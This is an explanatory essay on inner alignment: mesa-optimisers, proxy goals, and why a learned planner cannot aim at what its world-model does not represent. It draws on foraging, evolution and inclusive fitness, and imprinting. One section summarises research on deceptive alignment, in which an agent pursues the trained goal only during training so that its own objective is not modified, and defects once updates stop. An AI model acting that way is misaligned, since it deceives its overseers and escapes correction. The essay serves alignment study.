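# Giving a learned optimiser a goal it has no concept for

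## Why a learned optimiser can only aim at what it represents

Engineers who build an AI system by machine learning choose a measure of success and run a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The resulting system may plan, which means that it predicts what various actions would lead to and picks the one whose predicted result rates best by some internal standard. Training also produces that standard, which may differ from the measure the engineers chose. One reason for such differences is that a planner rates outcomes in the terms it uses to predict them, and those terms may leave out what its designers care about.

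Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). As an example, a simulated forager moves through a landscape of edible items and decides which to eat. The simulator tracks what each item contains and gives a reward for every nourishing meal. The base optimiser is the process that selects or adjusts the system, here gradient descent, which changes the forager's parameters in small steps towards higher reward. The base objective is the measure it selects by, here the reward for nourishment. The trained forager may contain a world-model, a part that represents how things are and predicts the results of actions. If it also searches through possible routes and meals for the ones with the best predicted outcome, it is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a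 learned system a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. The prefix comes from Greek, and Hubinger uses it as the opposite of "meta", as he explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on what goes on inside it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the optimising. Good results on the base objective therefore do not show that a system is a mesa-optimiser, or which mesa-objective it has if it is one. The base optimiser picks the parameters θ that maximise the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the behaviour that those parameters produce. The mesa-optimiser picks π_θ to maximise O_mesa. Since O_mesa does not appear in what the base optimiser maximises, training acts on it only through behaviour.

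In their standard illustration, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and they lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. A proxy is a feature that went along with the target in training and that the system pursues instead. Presumably the agent could have represented doors, and training merely failed to settle which of two available objectives it would get. When the system lacks the concept, the right objective is not among the candidates.

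### The argument in steps

Let w stand for a complete state of the world and φ(w) for the state that the world-model assigns to it. An objective U gives a number to each model state. For every action, the planner predicts the probability of each model state m, multiplies it by U(m), and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The state of the world affects this calculation only through φ.

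If the world-model represents two worlds, w1 and w2, identically, then φ(w1) = φ(w2), and so U(φ(w1)) = U(φ(w2)) for every objective U. If the designers prefer w1 to w2, no objective defined on model states can reproduce their preference. Training the objective alone for longer cannot help, because it only replaces one U with another. The same is true if the model represents probabilities, because two worlds that lead to the same beliefs get the same score.

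People are sometimes in this position too. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to specify human values to an AI, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. The pictures correspond to φ. The person has the concept of genocide and lacks only the information, so the example fits the equation better than it illustrates a missing concept. A forager with no variable for nourishment is worse off, because no picture would help it.

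People disagree about how strong a conclusion this supports. One commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that an objective "isn't even well-defined outside the ontology of the data/prior", where an ontology is the set of kinds of thing a model uses to describe the world. On that view, the question of how a sweetness-only forager values nourishment has no answer. Hubinger and colleagues make the milder claim that a system that cannot represent the base objective perfectly can at best be "approximately aligned", with some error left however well training goes. The milder claim seems more useful because it lets us ask how large the error is. The best available U gives each model state the average value, to the designers, of the worlds that share that state, weighted by how often each world appeared in training. The error can therefore be small while those frequencies hold, but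 it can grow without limit once they change.

### Sweetness and nourishment

In this example, the forager's world-model registers only whether food is sweet. In training, the rule "take what is sweet" yields a nourishing meal 95% of the time. If a nourishing meal counts as +1 and an empty one as −1, a sweet item is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average.

Then artificial sweeteners add about 138 items that taste sweet but have no nutritional value. The 95 nourishing items remain, but they are now only 40% of the 238 sweet items, and the average worth of a sweet item has dropped to 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. By the designers' measure, the forager would do better to avoid sweet items. It keeps eating them, and by the mesa-objective its situation has improved, because there are now 238 items to take instead of 100. The mesa-objective cannot reflect the drop in average worth, because the change occurred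 entirely among worlds that φ maps to the same state. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the human taste for sweet food as a real example of this.

If training continues in the new environment, gradient descent can push the value of sweetness below zero. The forager then refuses all 238 items, including the 95 that would have fed it. With only one variable, it can eat either every sweet item or none, so any further improvement requires a second variable.

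A real animal would notice that it was still hungry after eating an empty item. A forager that registers its energy level an hour after a meal would likewise predict different states for a nourishing item and an empty one, so the argument in this form would not apply to it. The argument applies only where the world-model merges the two worlds over the whole period it predicts, which depends on the particular system.

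### Four reasons for the same behaviour

Engineers who find their forager eating sweeteners could be facing any of four situations.

The forager's world-model may have no concept of nourishment, meaning it neither represents nourishment directly nor computes it from what it does represent. In that case, changing the objective alone won't help, because the forager needs new inputs or further learning before it can aim at nourishment.

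Or the forager could build the concept from others it has. It may have no variable for nourishment, but it may register its energy after an hour, its body weight and how fast it heals, and some combination of these would track nourishment well enough. An adequate objective then exists, but it is longer than "sweet", and training may never reach it.

The concept may also be present without anyone knowing where it is. A world-model that predicts health will probably contain some pattern that tracks nourishment, but the pattern is unlabelled and sits among millions of numbers, so the designers cannot connect a reward to it. John Wentworth, who wrote *The Pointers Problem*, stresses this point and calls the question of whether the concept exists a strict subset of the problem of pointing to it. A pointer is whatever connects a system's motivation to one particular concept. If the system contains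 a structure that corresponds to the human concept, a pointer is possible in principle, but some person or process still has to construct it.

Lastly, researchers may find the concept in a system that isn't motivated by it. They can tell from the forager's internal activity which items would nourish it, but the forager walks past those items to the sweeteners. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* discusses an AI that fully understands that its programmers meant something else, but cares about what they meant only as a means to an end. According to the essay, this happens because a trained model's knowledge is not part of its goal function. Likewise, *trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* treats getting the concept into the system and getting the system to care about it as two parts of the challenge.

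All four foragers eat the same things, so the engineers can't tell which one they have by watching what it eats. The foragers also need different remedies. Better inputs may give a forager a concept it lacks, but may not make it use a concept it already has. Tying the reward to a variable found inside the forager works only if that variable exists.

### How a base objective can enter a learned system

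Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways that information about the base objective can reach a mesa-optimiser. In internalisation, the information arrives through training, which changes the parameters until the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective. In modelling, it arrives through the system's inputs and becomes part of the world-model, as knowledge about what training rewards. Modelling alone does not determine what the system will do with that knowledge.

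Training may modify the mesa-objective so that it points to the modelled information, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. The forager would then pursue whatever its own model identifies as the thing the simulator rewards, and its target would improve as the model improved. Alternatively, the mesa-objective may stay the same while the system satisfies the base objective as a means to its own end, which they call deceptive alignment. This forager would still aim for sweetness, but would eat nourishing food during training so that training didn't change its objective.

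"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates deception with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, while the mesa-objective counts visits to corner B over five episodes. Parameter updates can happen only after the first two episodes. If the agent heads for B at once, training rewrites its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and B in the rest, it reaches B three times. Three conditions must hold for deception to serve the mesa-objective better. The mesa-objective has to extend beyond the next parameter update. The system has to model that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end.

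It is unclear whether a real training process would favour internalising the base objective, pointing to it, or deception. An internalised objective has to contain the whole specification, whereas a system that points or deceives can get some of the details from its surroundings, which makes its program shorter. But getting those details takes computation at every run, and watching for chances to defect takes more. Pointing requires a model of the base objective, but once that model exists, deception may also be possible, and a deceptive system behaves in training just as a pointing one would. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that more paths lead to deception than to robust alignment, because most objectives that fit the training data are proxies. They call the analysis speculative, and it contains no experiment that would settle the question.

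Pointing and deception both require a model of the target, so a forager that registers only sweetness can neither point to nourishment nor pretend to pursue it. Until its world-model grows to include nourishment, internalisation is the only route available. When the world-model does grow, the mesa-objective already in place will most likely be a proxy.

### When training builds the feature inside the objective

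Internalisation looks at first like a counterexample to the argument, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter, including those of the scoring rule. It might build a detector for nourishment there, and the forager would then aim at something its world-model never had a variable for.

This can happen, so it is too strong to say, as is common, that a system needs a ready-made variable for its target in the world-model before it can pursue that target. If the forager predicts the colour, texture and smell of what it will find, training could build a concept of nourishment from these inside the scoring rule. But in that case φ never merged the nourishing item with the empty one, and the forager could have composed the concept all along. If the predictions contain only sweetness, no scoring rule that works on them can recover the missing information, so gradient descent has to enlarge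 the world-model too. It can do so only if the inputs differ between the nourishing item and the empty one. A scoring rule that read the raw inputs instead of the predictions could rate only what is already in front of the forager, which would not help it choose between plans. Hubinger and colleagues give an example where the inputs carry no trace of the target. Early humans could not have detected DNA with their senses, so they would have needed an inborn model of it.

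The argument therefore holds, provided that "represents" refers to the whole system. The training data must still meet a demanding requirement.

The data must contain cases in which the proxy and the target differ, and the reward must score those cases correctly. In the forager's first environment, 5 sweet items in 100 were empty. A perfect detector would have let it skip those five, raising the average worth of a sweet item from 0.90 to 0.95. In the environment with sweeteners, a forager that has learned to refuse everything sweet gets an average of 0 per sweet item. The same detector would raise that to 0.40, a gain eight times as large. A good proxy therefore weakens the pressure to replace it. Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies save computation, because a system with a proxy does not have to work out at every step how its actions affect the real target.

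Training data can also contain information that distinguishes two possible goals, but that information may have no effect on which one the system learns. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward comes when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, which shows that it depends on the lamp. But a system that maximises button presses behaves identically in this environment to one that maximises lamplight, and training selects on behaviour.

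Adversarial training, in which the trainers look for situations where the system goes wrong, could supply the missing cases. According to Hubinger and colleagues, for every objective that training reaches more easily than the base objective, it would have to find a situation where the two conflict and the reward favours the base objective. If ease of reaching depends only on length in bits, the difficulty grows exponentially with the complexity of the target. A target of 20 bits has about a million shorter rivals, and one of 40 bits has about a trillion. These figures suggest why a complicated target is hard to single out, although fewer examples may be needed because one well-chosen situation can eliminate many rivals at once.

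Experiments on small games give some hope that training can instil the true goal even when the cases that separate it from a proxy are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with methods in which an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent obtained. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on exactly the levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, so in nearly every configuration the adversary picked those levels more often than chance would. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, all the regret-based methods led to the true goal when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the two, and some succeeded with fewer. Random drawing failed at percentages where these methods succeeded. However, the adversary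 relies on a reward that is correct on the separating levels, and it can only amplify cases already in the pool, which won't include sweeteners if the designers haven't thought of them.

### Whether present systems are mesa-optimisers

Researchers disagree about how far any of this describes the AI systems now in use. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day, and cited the human brain, which evolution produced, as proof that they can exist. They also used a toy model, which they said made many questionable simplifications, to show why training might favour mesa-optimisers. Suppose the base optimiser has a total optimising effort P, and the system it builds must handle N quite different situations. If the system uses effort x of its own in each situation, and building a system able to do this takes effort f(x), then the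 effort available per situation is (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks but x does not, so varied tasks favour systems that do their own searching. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws a firmer conclusion from similar considerations, arguing that compact programs, varied environments and tasks that need planning together make mesa-optimisation "likely in capable systems".

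Researchers disagree about whether mesa-optimisation arises in language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* holds that it can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* reports a conversation with someone who did not believe the worry applied to pure predictors such as GPT, and replies that nobody has the formal tools to say when mesa-optimisers arise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write that before reinforcement learning, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and that someone has to train them to act as optimisers. They gave several 2025 models the same questions and coding tasks repeatedly, and split the errors into a consistent part, which steady pursuit of a wrong goal would produce, and a part that varied from run to run. The varying share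 grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. These results are evidence against steady pursuit of one wrong goal, but weaker evidence against internal search, since a noisy search, or one that starts from a different guess each time, would also produce scattered errors.

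*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) examined a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encodes the next task before the model begins to write it. A read-out from these heads described the coming operation correctly about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the code for it began. When the researchers transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++. They argue that the model works the goal out again from the prompt as it writes, rather than retaining it. The model does represent a target and use it to guide its actions, but the target came from the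 prompt, and the experiment does not show the model comparing alternatives by a score, as the definition of a mesa-optimiser requires. Some game-playing networks provide better evidence of learned planning.

The central step of the representability argument does not depend on how this dispute ends. A network that turns internal states into actions without any search will also treat two worlds alike if its internal state is the same in both. Search does affect the behaviour that follows. A forager with only fixed habits eats the sweeteners it comes across, while one that plans will cross the whole landscape to reach them.

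## Evolution and genetic fitness

Natural selection is the standard example of a base optimiser whose product pursues something other than the base objective. It is the standard example because it produced human brains, and people certainly search for ways to reach goals, whereas researchers dispute whether present AI systems do. The base objective is inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies passed on through relatives it helps. Very few people aim at it. Writers on AI safety often explain this by pointing out that no brain had the concept of fitness while selection was shaping human motives. That explanation seems partly right, but our ancestors had the concept of a grandchild and still didn't evolve to want as many grandchildren as possible.

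### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

In its simplest sense, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. A sterile worker bee has a fitness of zero by that measure, which makes the existence of worker bees puzzling. The biologist William Hamilton gave the accepted explanation in 1964: a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it.

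The strength of this effect depends on the relatedness r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines r as the probability that two animals share a gene at a given place in the genome because both have copies of one ancestor's gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own fitness plus its effects on the fitness of every other organism in the population, each weighted by r. Hamilton's rule, which follows from this, is that a gene for helping spreads when rB > C, where B is what the recipient gains in reproduction and C is what the helper loses.

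Biologists have measured these quantities in long-tailed tits, small birds that sometimes help to feed another pair's chicks. According to *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, a brood has 8.9 chicks on average, 53% of them male, and a helper raises the proportion of males that survive to join the breeding population by 0.062. That makes B = 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062, or about 0.29 extra males. The helper's average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so rB is about 0.047. Helping also lowers the helper's own chance of survival by 0.23, which costs it about 0.06 surviving sons in the following year. Its relatedness to those sons would have been 0.48, so C is about 0.029. Since 0.047 is more than 0.029, the gene can spread. (The study also counts a small gain from the better survival of the chicks' father, which adds about 0.001.)

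Birds don't do this arithmetic, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule doesn't require an animal to recognise its relatives. If relatives tend to live close together, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Red squirrels appear to follow the rule quite closely. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* reports five adoptions of orphans among 2,230 litters over 19 years, all by relatives and all when rB exceeded C. Five cases are not many, but they suggest that an animal can behave as the rule predicts by responding to a few cues, without a concept of fitness.

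Human motives existed long before people had the concept of inclusive fitness. Gregor Mendel worked out in the 1860s that parents pass on traits in separate units, which biologists later called genes, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness a century after that.

### Drives in place of a goal

Selection can strengthen a desire only if individuals differ in how much of it they have and the difference is heritable. Our ancestors' world-models had no concept of fitness, so none of them could want it, and selection had no variation in that desire to act on. They did vary in how much they liked sweet food and sex, and in how much they cared about their standing in the group. These desires were associated with having more surviving offspring, so selection strengthened them. By the time biologists described fitness, people already had these other desires and used the new knowledge to satisfy them.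 For example, they developed contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

Selection might, in principle, have built the concept of fitness and the desire for it together. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains why this would have been much harder than adjusting a drive. Random mutations can easily make people like carrots a little more or less, and selection will keep whichever taste works best, however complicated the reasons. For people to eat carrots because they understand what carrots do for their descendants, selection would have to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body, again by trial and error. Even our present rudimentary knowledge of nutrition fills thousands of pages, while a basic grammar, which people may be born with in some form, fits into a couple of dozen.

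### A god who tries to make people want fitness

Peter Barnett's essay on aligning humans with inclusive genetic fitness turns the argument into an engineering problem. He imagines a god who is omnipotent but no cleverer than people are today. The god can kill, clone and threaten people, but can't simply rewire their brains, because nobody knows which changes would work. The god wants a population as intelligent as ours that cares about inclusive fitness above all, and for its own sake. People must both have the concept of inclusive fitness and care about it, and the god can pursue each through selection over many generations or learning within a lifetime. Barnett considers four proposals.

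The simplest approach is to punish proxies whenever they stop serving fitness. The god might make anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. But contraception already reduces the number of children people have, so this would only increase an existing penalty. Even then, it might not deter everyone, since some people choose to have vasectomies. After enough generations people might come to dislike contraception, but that dislike would be one more proxy alongside the existing drives for sex, comfort and status. Punishing a proxy in one situation doesn't give people the concept of fitness, and there are many other proxies.

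The god could use culture instead. Children would learn genetics from an early age, work out what fraction of their genes they share with each person they know, and learn to care about people in that proportion. This would supply the concept, and people often take their values from those around them. However, cultures change, as the history of religions shows, and individuals think for themselves. Someone might reason that all living things have DNA and a common ancestor, and end up wanting as many living things as possible. It would also be hard to tell who really cared about fitness and who only wanted approval. The god could move people to a culture that despises fitness and see who still cares about it, but even those people would have no reliable way to pass their conviction on to their children.

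Barnett's most violent proposal is to breed an innate sense of fitness. Whenever two people are about to have sex, the god asks them whether it will lead to a child. The god sometimes clones those who answer correctly and sometimes kills those who don't. People might respond by avoiding sex, so Barnett allows the god to travel through time to get around this. After many generations, people would know innately whether sex would lead to a child, and the god could then select those who had sex only when it would. Even so, these people would value reproductive sex, which is only one part of inclusive fitness. Barnett expects that more selection of this kind would add other drives, such as caring about siblings about as much as one's own children, but would never combine them into the abstract concept of inclusive fitness.

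His last proposal is to let people learn the concept during their lives and to breed a motivational "slot" for it to fill. He compares this to sexual attraction. Babies don't know what men and women are, but they learn the difference, and most later become attracted to one or the other. To create a slot for fitness, the god would force a society to treat knowledge and pursuit of fitness as extremely attractive for tens to thousands of generations. But people in such a society could pursue fitness for status and sex, and would drop it when it no longer brought them either.

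The objection to the slot seems less decisive than the others. The god could create situations where fitness and status conflict, for instance by secretly offering people a way to have more surviving relatives that would damage their reputation, and then favour those who accept. That would work only against rival motives the god had thought of. But the general method has precedents in nature. A genome can attach a drive to something the animal has yet to learn, as when a newly hatched duckling learns whom to follow.

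### Learning from pleasure and planning for it

People sometimes similarly claim that nobody before modern times had the concept of pleasure, so nobody could have pursued it as such. To assess this claim, we need to distinguish between learning from pleasure and planning to obtain it.

When a rat presses a lever and gets sugar, a signal in its brain strengthens whatever led to the press, so the rat presses the lever more often. The rat may represent the lever and the sugar, but the signal changes its habits whether or not the rat represents the signal. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust a network that never receives the reward as an input.

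To plan for pleasure itself, the rat would have to predict how much it would enjoy various things and choose among them for that reason. Choosing between sugar and warmth doesn't show this, because the rat's brain may rate them on a common scale without representing the scale. An interest in the feeling apart from its usual causes would be a clearer sign. Someone who takes an unfamiliar drug because other people say it feels good is planning for pleasure, and needs a concept of pleasure to do so.

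Ancient Greek philosophers had that concept. In Plato's *Philebus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates asks a defender of pleasure whether he would accept a life full of the greatest pleasures but without memory, knowledge or judgement. Socrates argues that the man wouldn't know he was enjoying himself and couldn't work out how to enjoy himself later, so he would be living the life of a mollusc. This is close to the distinction between the rat and the drug-taker. The Cyrenaics, a school that traced itself to Plato's contemporary Aristippus, made the pleasure of the moment their goal and valued happiness only for the particular pleasures in it. Epicurus, writing a few decades after Plato's death, advised people to plan for pleasure, which required no knowledge of the brain. He told them to turn down pleasures that would bring greater discomfort and to accept pains that would bring greater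 pleasure later.

The claim is therefore false for people who lived more than 2,300 years ago, and probably for people long before that, since anyone who could talk about what felt good had most of what the concept requires. It could hold for ancestors that learned from reward but couldn't represent their own feelings. This very likely describes early vertebrates. It may also describe the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, though it's hard to tell from an ape's behaviour whether it represents its own feelings.

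People had a concept of pleasure, but not all of them made it their goal. In the *Philebus*, Socrates ranks pleasure fifth among goods. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay that defends evolution's results, observes that most people today would refuse to trade their ordinary lives for artificial bliss. Still, people could form the concept of pleasure from feelings they already had, whereas they had no feeling that corresponded to how many copies of their genes their cousins were passing on.

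### A light that shows fitness

Researchers have asked what would happen if people did have such a feeling, in the form of a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants. The equivalent in machine learning is to show a network its own reward during training.

The light wouldn't tell people how to find food or persuade a rival, so they would still have to make plans, but it would help them judge which plans were promising. Someone might notice that the light came on after she treated a wound in a certain way, and do the same next time. Her world-model would now contain a variable closely connected with fitness, so selection could act on how much people wanted the light to come on.

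It's less clear how the light would work. Whether an action increases fitness depends on what the person does afterwards. For example, moving to another valley may lead to more descendants if the person finds a partner there, but to none otherwise. The light would therefore have to be based on a prediction of the person's later behaviour or on the actual results, which might come only after the person had died. Some AI systems have the same difficulty because they receive their only reward at the end of a game. One suggestion is to join several games into one long game, so that the system has access to its earlier scores while it plays the later games.

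Even if the light were perfectly accurate, people might want the light itself rather than fitness. The two desires would lead to the same actions until somebody discovered how to switch the light on directly. Selection would start to work against people who did so only then, when the desire for the light was already well established. The light would give people's world-models a variable they could pursue, but whether people pursued the light or the fitness it measured would still depend on selection.

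### Ancestors who knew about descendants

Long before Mendel, people had a rough measure of genetic fitness in the number of their surviving grandchildren. This isn't the same as inclusive fitness, but it is much closer to it than food or status is. Yet selection didn't make people plan for grandchildren above everything else, as we would expect if lacking the concept of fitness were the main reason they don't aim at it. Many people like the idea of a couple of grandchildren but would find the idea of a hundred exhausting, and on most days they think more about comfort, friends and their reputation than about having grandchildren.

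Defenders of the missing-concept explanation reply that a desire has to meet several conditions before selection can strengthen it. People must sometimes have the desire and use it to make plans. They must carry out the plans, and the plans must leave more descendants than their other drives would have. Genes must also affect how strong the desire is. Without the concept, a desire fails the first condition. The desire for grandchildren could have met that condition and failed a later one. On this reply, the concept is necessary for the desire but not sufficient. That seems correct, but it means the missing concept can't be the whole explanation of human motives.

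Two economic models suggest why planning for descendants might have worked badly. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual can accept or reject an option such as eating a piece of meat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and it has probability p if the individual eats and q if not. The individual has to estimate these probabilities from unreliable signs. Success is worth 1 to the individual, and eating is itself worth an additional y. The individual eats if y plus the estimate of p is greater than the estimate of q.

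If the estimates make the best use of the signs, the best value of y is zero, so an individual who cares only about descendants does better than one who also likes food. But if the individual misinterprets the signs, a value of y other than zero almost always does better. Suppose food has been plentiful for years, and the individual estimates that eating the meat would lower the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.78, because a rival is nearby. In fact a famine may be coming, and eating would raise the chance from 0.75 to 0.80. An individual who wants only descendants leaves the meat and misses the 0.05 gain. One who also likes meat, with y = 0.03, eats it. But the same individual would also go on a hunting trip for meat after correctly estimating that it would lower the chance of success by 0.01. Samuelson and Swinkels use this conflict to explain temptation, arguing that it can be advantageous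 for a drive to be stronger when the food is in front of us than when we have to go and get it.

The individual in this model already has a concept of success and wants it, but lacks an accurate understanding of how actions lead to it. Samuelson and Swinkels add that a drive needs to cover only the part of an action's value that the individual doesn't already take into account. People who like sex and know what leads to it don't need a separate taste for courtship.

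Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar result by considering what nature and the individual each know. They metaphorically treat nature as a designer that knows facts which stayed the same throughout evolution, such as that fatty food is a good energy source. The individual knows local facts, such as where the prey is today. If the individual knew both kinds of fact, a desire for offspring alone would lead to the best choices. Nature could also build an automaton with a built-in reward for the right action in every possible situation, but the list would be immense. Rayo and Robson therefore consider an individual who doesn't know nature's facts and whose tastes don't change with local circumstances. Under certain assumptions, they prove that this individual makes the best possible choices if utility has the form y + α(x, s), where y is now the number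 of offspring, x is the action and s is what nature knows. The α term is a liking for certain actions, such as eating fatty food, and in general the result fails without it.

Someone with this utility function would give up some of the offspring they expected to have in exchange for more food. In the ancestral environment this led to more offspring, because the person's expectations did not account for how valuable food was. Rayo and Robson conclude that selection would not have changed this among hunter-gatherers. But if s changes and α does not, people keep valuing fatty food at the old rate, much as the forager keeps eating sweeteners.

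Both models show how such drives could have evolved, but neither tests whether they evolved for this reason. Our ancestors lacked both the concept of inclusive fitness and the knowledge of what causes it, so we can't learn from human history which lack mattered more. Grandchildren are a more informative case because our ancestors lacked only the knowledge of causes, and selection still produced a mixture of drives.

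### Whether selection has a target

Some critics reject the comparison because, they argue, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the goal of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes light-coloured moths has 50 light ones and 50 dark ones. She lets all the light moths breed but only 25 of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds has four offspring. The average fitness of the light moths is 4 and that of the dark moths is 2. These numbers accurately describe her choices, but she was selecting for lightness. In nature, birds that eat conspicuous moths select in a similar way. In English industrial cities, they favoured dark moths while the soot lasted, and then light ones again.

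On this view, the target therefore changes, and selection can even lower average fitness. Trees did well by shading their neighbours when they were rare among bushes. Once every plant had a trunk, they all shaded each other and had less energy left for fruit. If selection favoured a mixture of desires for food, sex, status and children, then people who act on that mixture are doing what selection favoured. The mathematics of Hamilton's rule gives the critics some support. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general form of the rule applies to every case of natural selection, even where relatedness (r) is zero, and is so abstract that biologists can reasonably dispute what it explains.

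One reply is that selection always favours leaving more copies than one's rivals, while the traits that achieve this change with circumstances. Similarly, a program that learns Go is always rewarded for winning, although the tactics that win depend on the opponent. The critics respond that Go training consistently pushes a program towards winning positions, while selection can completely reverse direction. For example, some bacteria evolve a toxin together with an antidote, lose the toxin when all their surviving rivals are immune, and then lose the antidote, after which producing the toxin becomes an advantage again.

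*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is an online dialogue between two writers. The one who had argued that humans are misaligned came to agree that evolution has no utility function, because it doesn't plan. He kept the weaker claim that a process that selected very hard for one thing produced a planner that tries to do another. That claim is enough for the representability argument, which concerns what people could want and doesn't depend on evolution wanting anything. The critics' point matters more when someone uses evolution to predict how AI systems will turn out. Engineers can keep a reward fixed, and, as Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, evolution selected learning processes that start from scratch in every life, which is not how engineers train AI systems.

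### People who want children

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* objects that people can now have sex without having children, yet many choose to have children anyway, and some go through fertility treatment. One speaker in the dialogue on misalignment estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that evolution works through many individual failures, so we should judge it by the population, which can do very well even if hardly any individual aims at fitness.

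The other side replies that the size of the population doesn't show what people want. Technology helps with almost any goal, so the population may have grown as a by-product of people seeking food, safety and comfort. A better test is what people do when they have more choice. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, the period in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things.

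A commenter on the "Pretty Good" essay offers a starker test. A man can have hundreds of children by donating sperm, for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two, so nearly all of them pass up a fitness increase of more than 10,000%. The commenter says the largest advantage geneticists have found in human evolution, for the genes that let adults digest milk, was about 5%. Men have no drive to donate because, as people often point out, there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have favoured using them. But a man who wanted fitness and knew about sperm banks wouldn't need a special drive, because he could work out that donating served his goal, just as people who want to get rich take up opportunities that didn't exist when they were born.

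People nevertheless do want children, often strongly enough to reshape their lives. They want a child they can see, raise and love, which is something people have long been able to represent. An adopted child can satisfy this wish completely, while a child conceived from a sperm or egg donation, whom the donor never meets, hardly satisfies the donor's wish at all, even though the child carries half of the donor's genes.

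## Imprinting in young birds

A gosling hatches with no concept of its mother. Within about a day it follows her around, calls when it loses her and keeps away from other large animals. Biologists call this filial imprinting. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes it as a process in which a young animal follows a conspicuous object, learns its characteristics and then restricts its social preferences to that object.

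Natural selection is the base optimiser here too, but it has done better than it did with genetic fitness. Something in the genome sets up part of the link between a drive and a concept that the gosling has yet to form.

### Why a genome cannot address a learned concept

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that this should be very hard, because a genome is in much the same position as an AI engineer. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a fairly human concept of a tree. They could give it an objective that looks up the number of trees in its world-model. But they couldn't write the look-up before training, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will encode trees, or in what form.

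Turner thinks the same is true of a person's concept of death. The human world-model is probably in the cortex, which probably starts with random connections. Even the area that handles language varies from person to person. If the cortex does start out random, a genome can't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death, or directly attach a feeling to the thought of cheating on a partner or losing status. The genome does shape the whole adult brain indirectly, just as a training procedure and a dataset shape a network, but engineers who have chosen both still can't tell when the network is representing a tree.

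Turner makes an exception for the senses. The cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places, so a genome could specify a circuit that responds to cute faces and connect it to a reward.

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: genomes have overcome the problem in a way that engineers could copy, they have overcome it in a way that engineers couldn't copy, or they can't directly address most of the concepts that matter to people. He favours the last possibility, which would mean that people come to care about their families through some simpler, indirect process. He hopes engineers can imitate that process.

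One objection is that concepts might form in predictable places relative to each other, with detectors for edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further on. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, so they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce.

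Turner's confidence has varied a lot. He first put the probability that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%, because researchers had used a technique called gradient routing to control roughly where a network stores what it learns. A tenfold increase after one engineering result suggests that the argument relies heavily on the assumption that nothing controls where concepts form.

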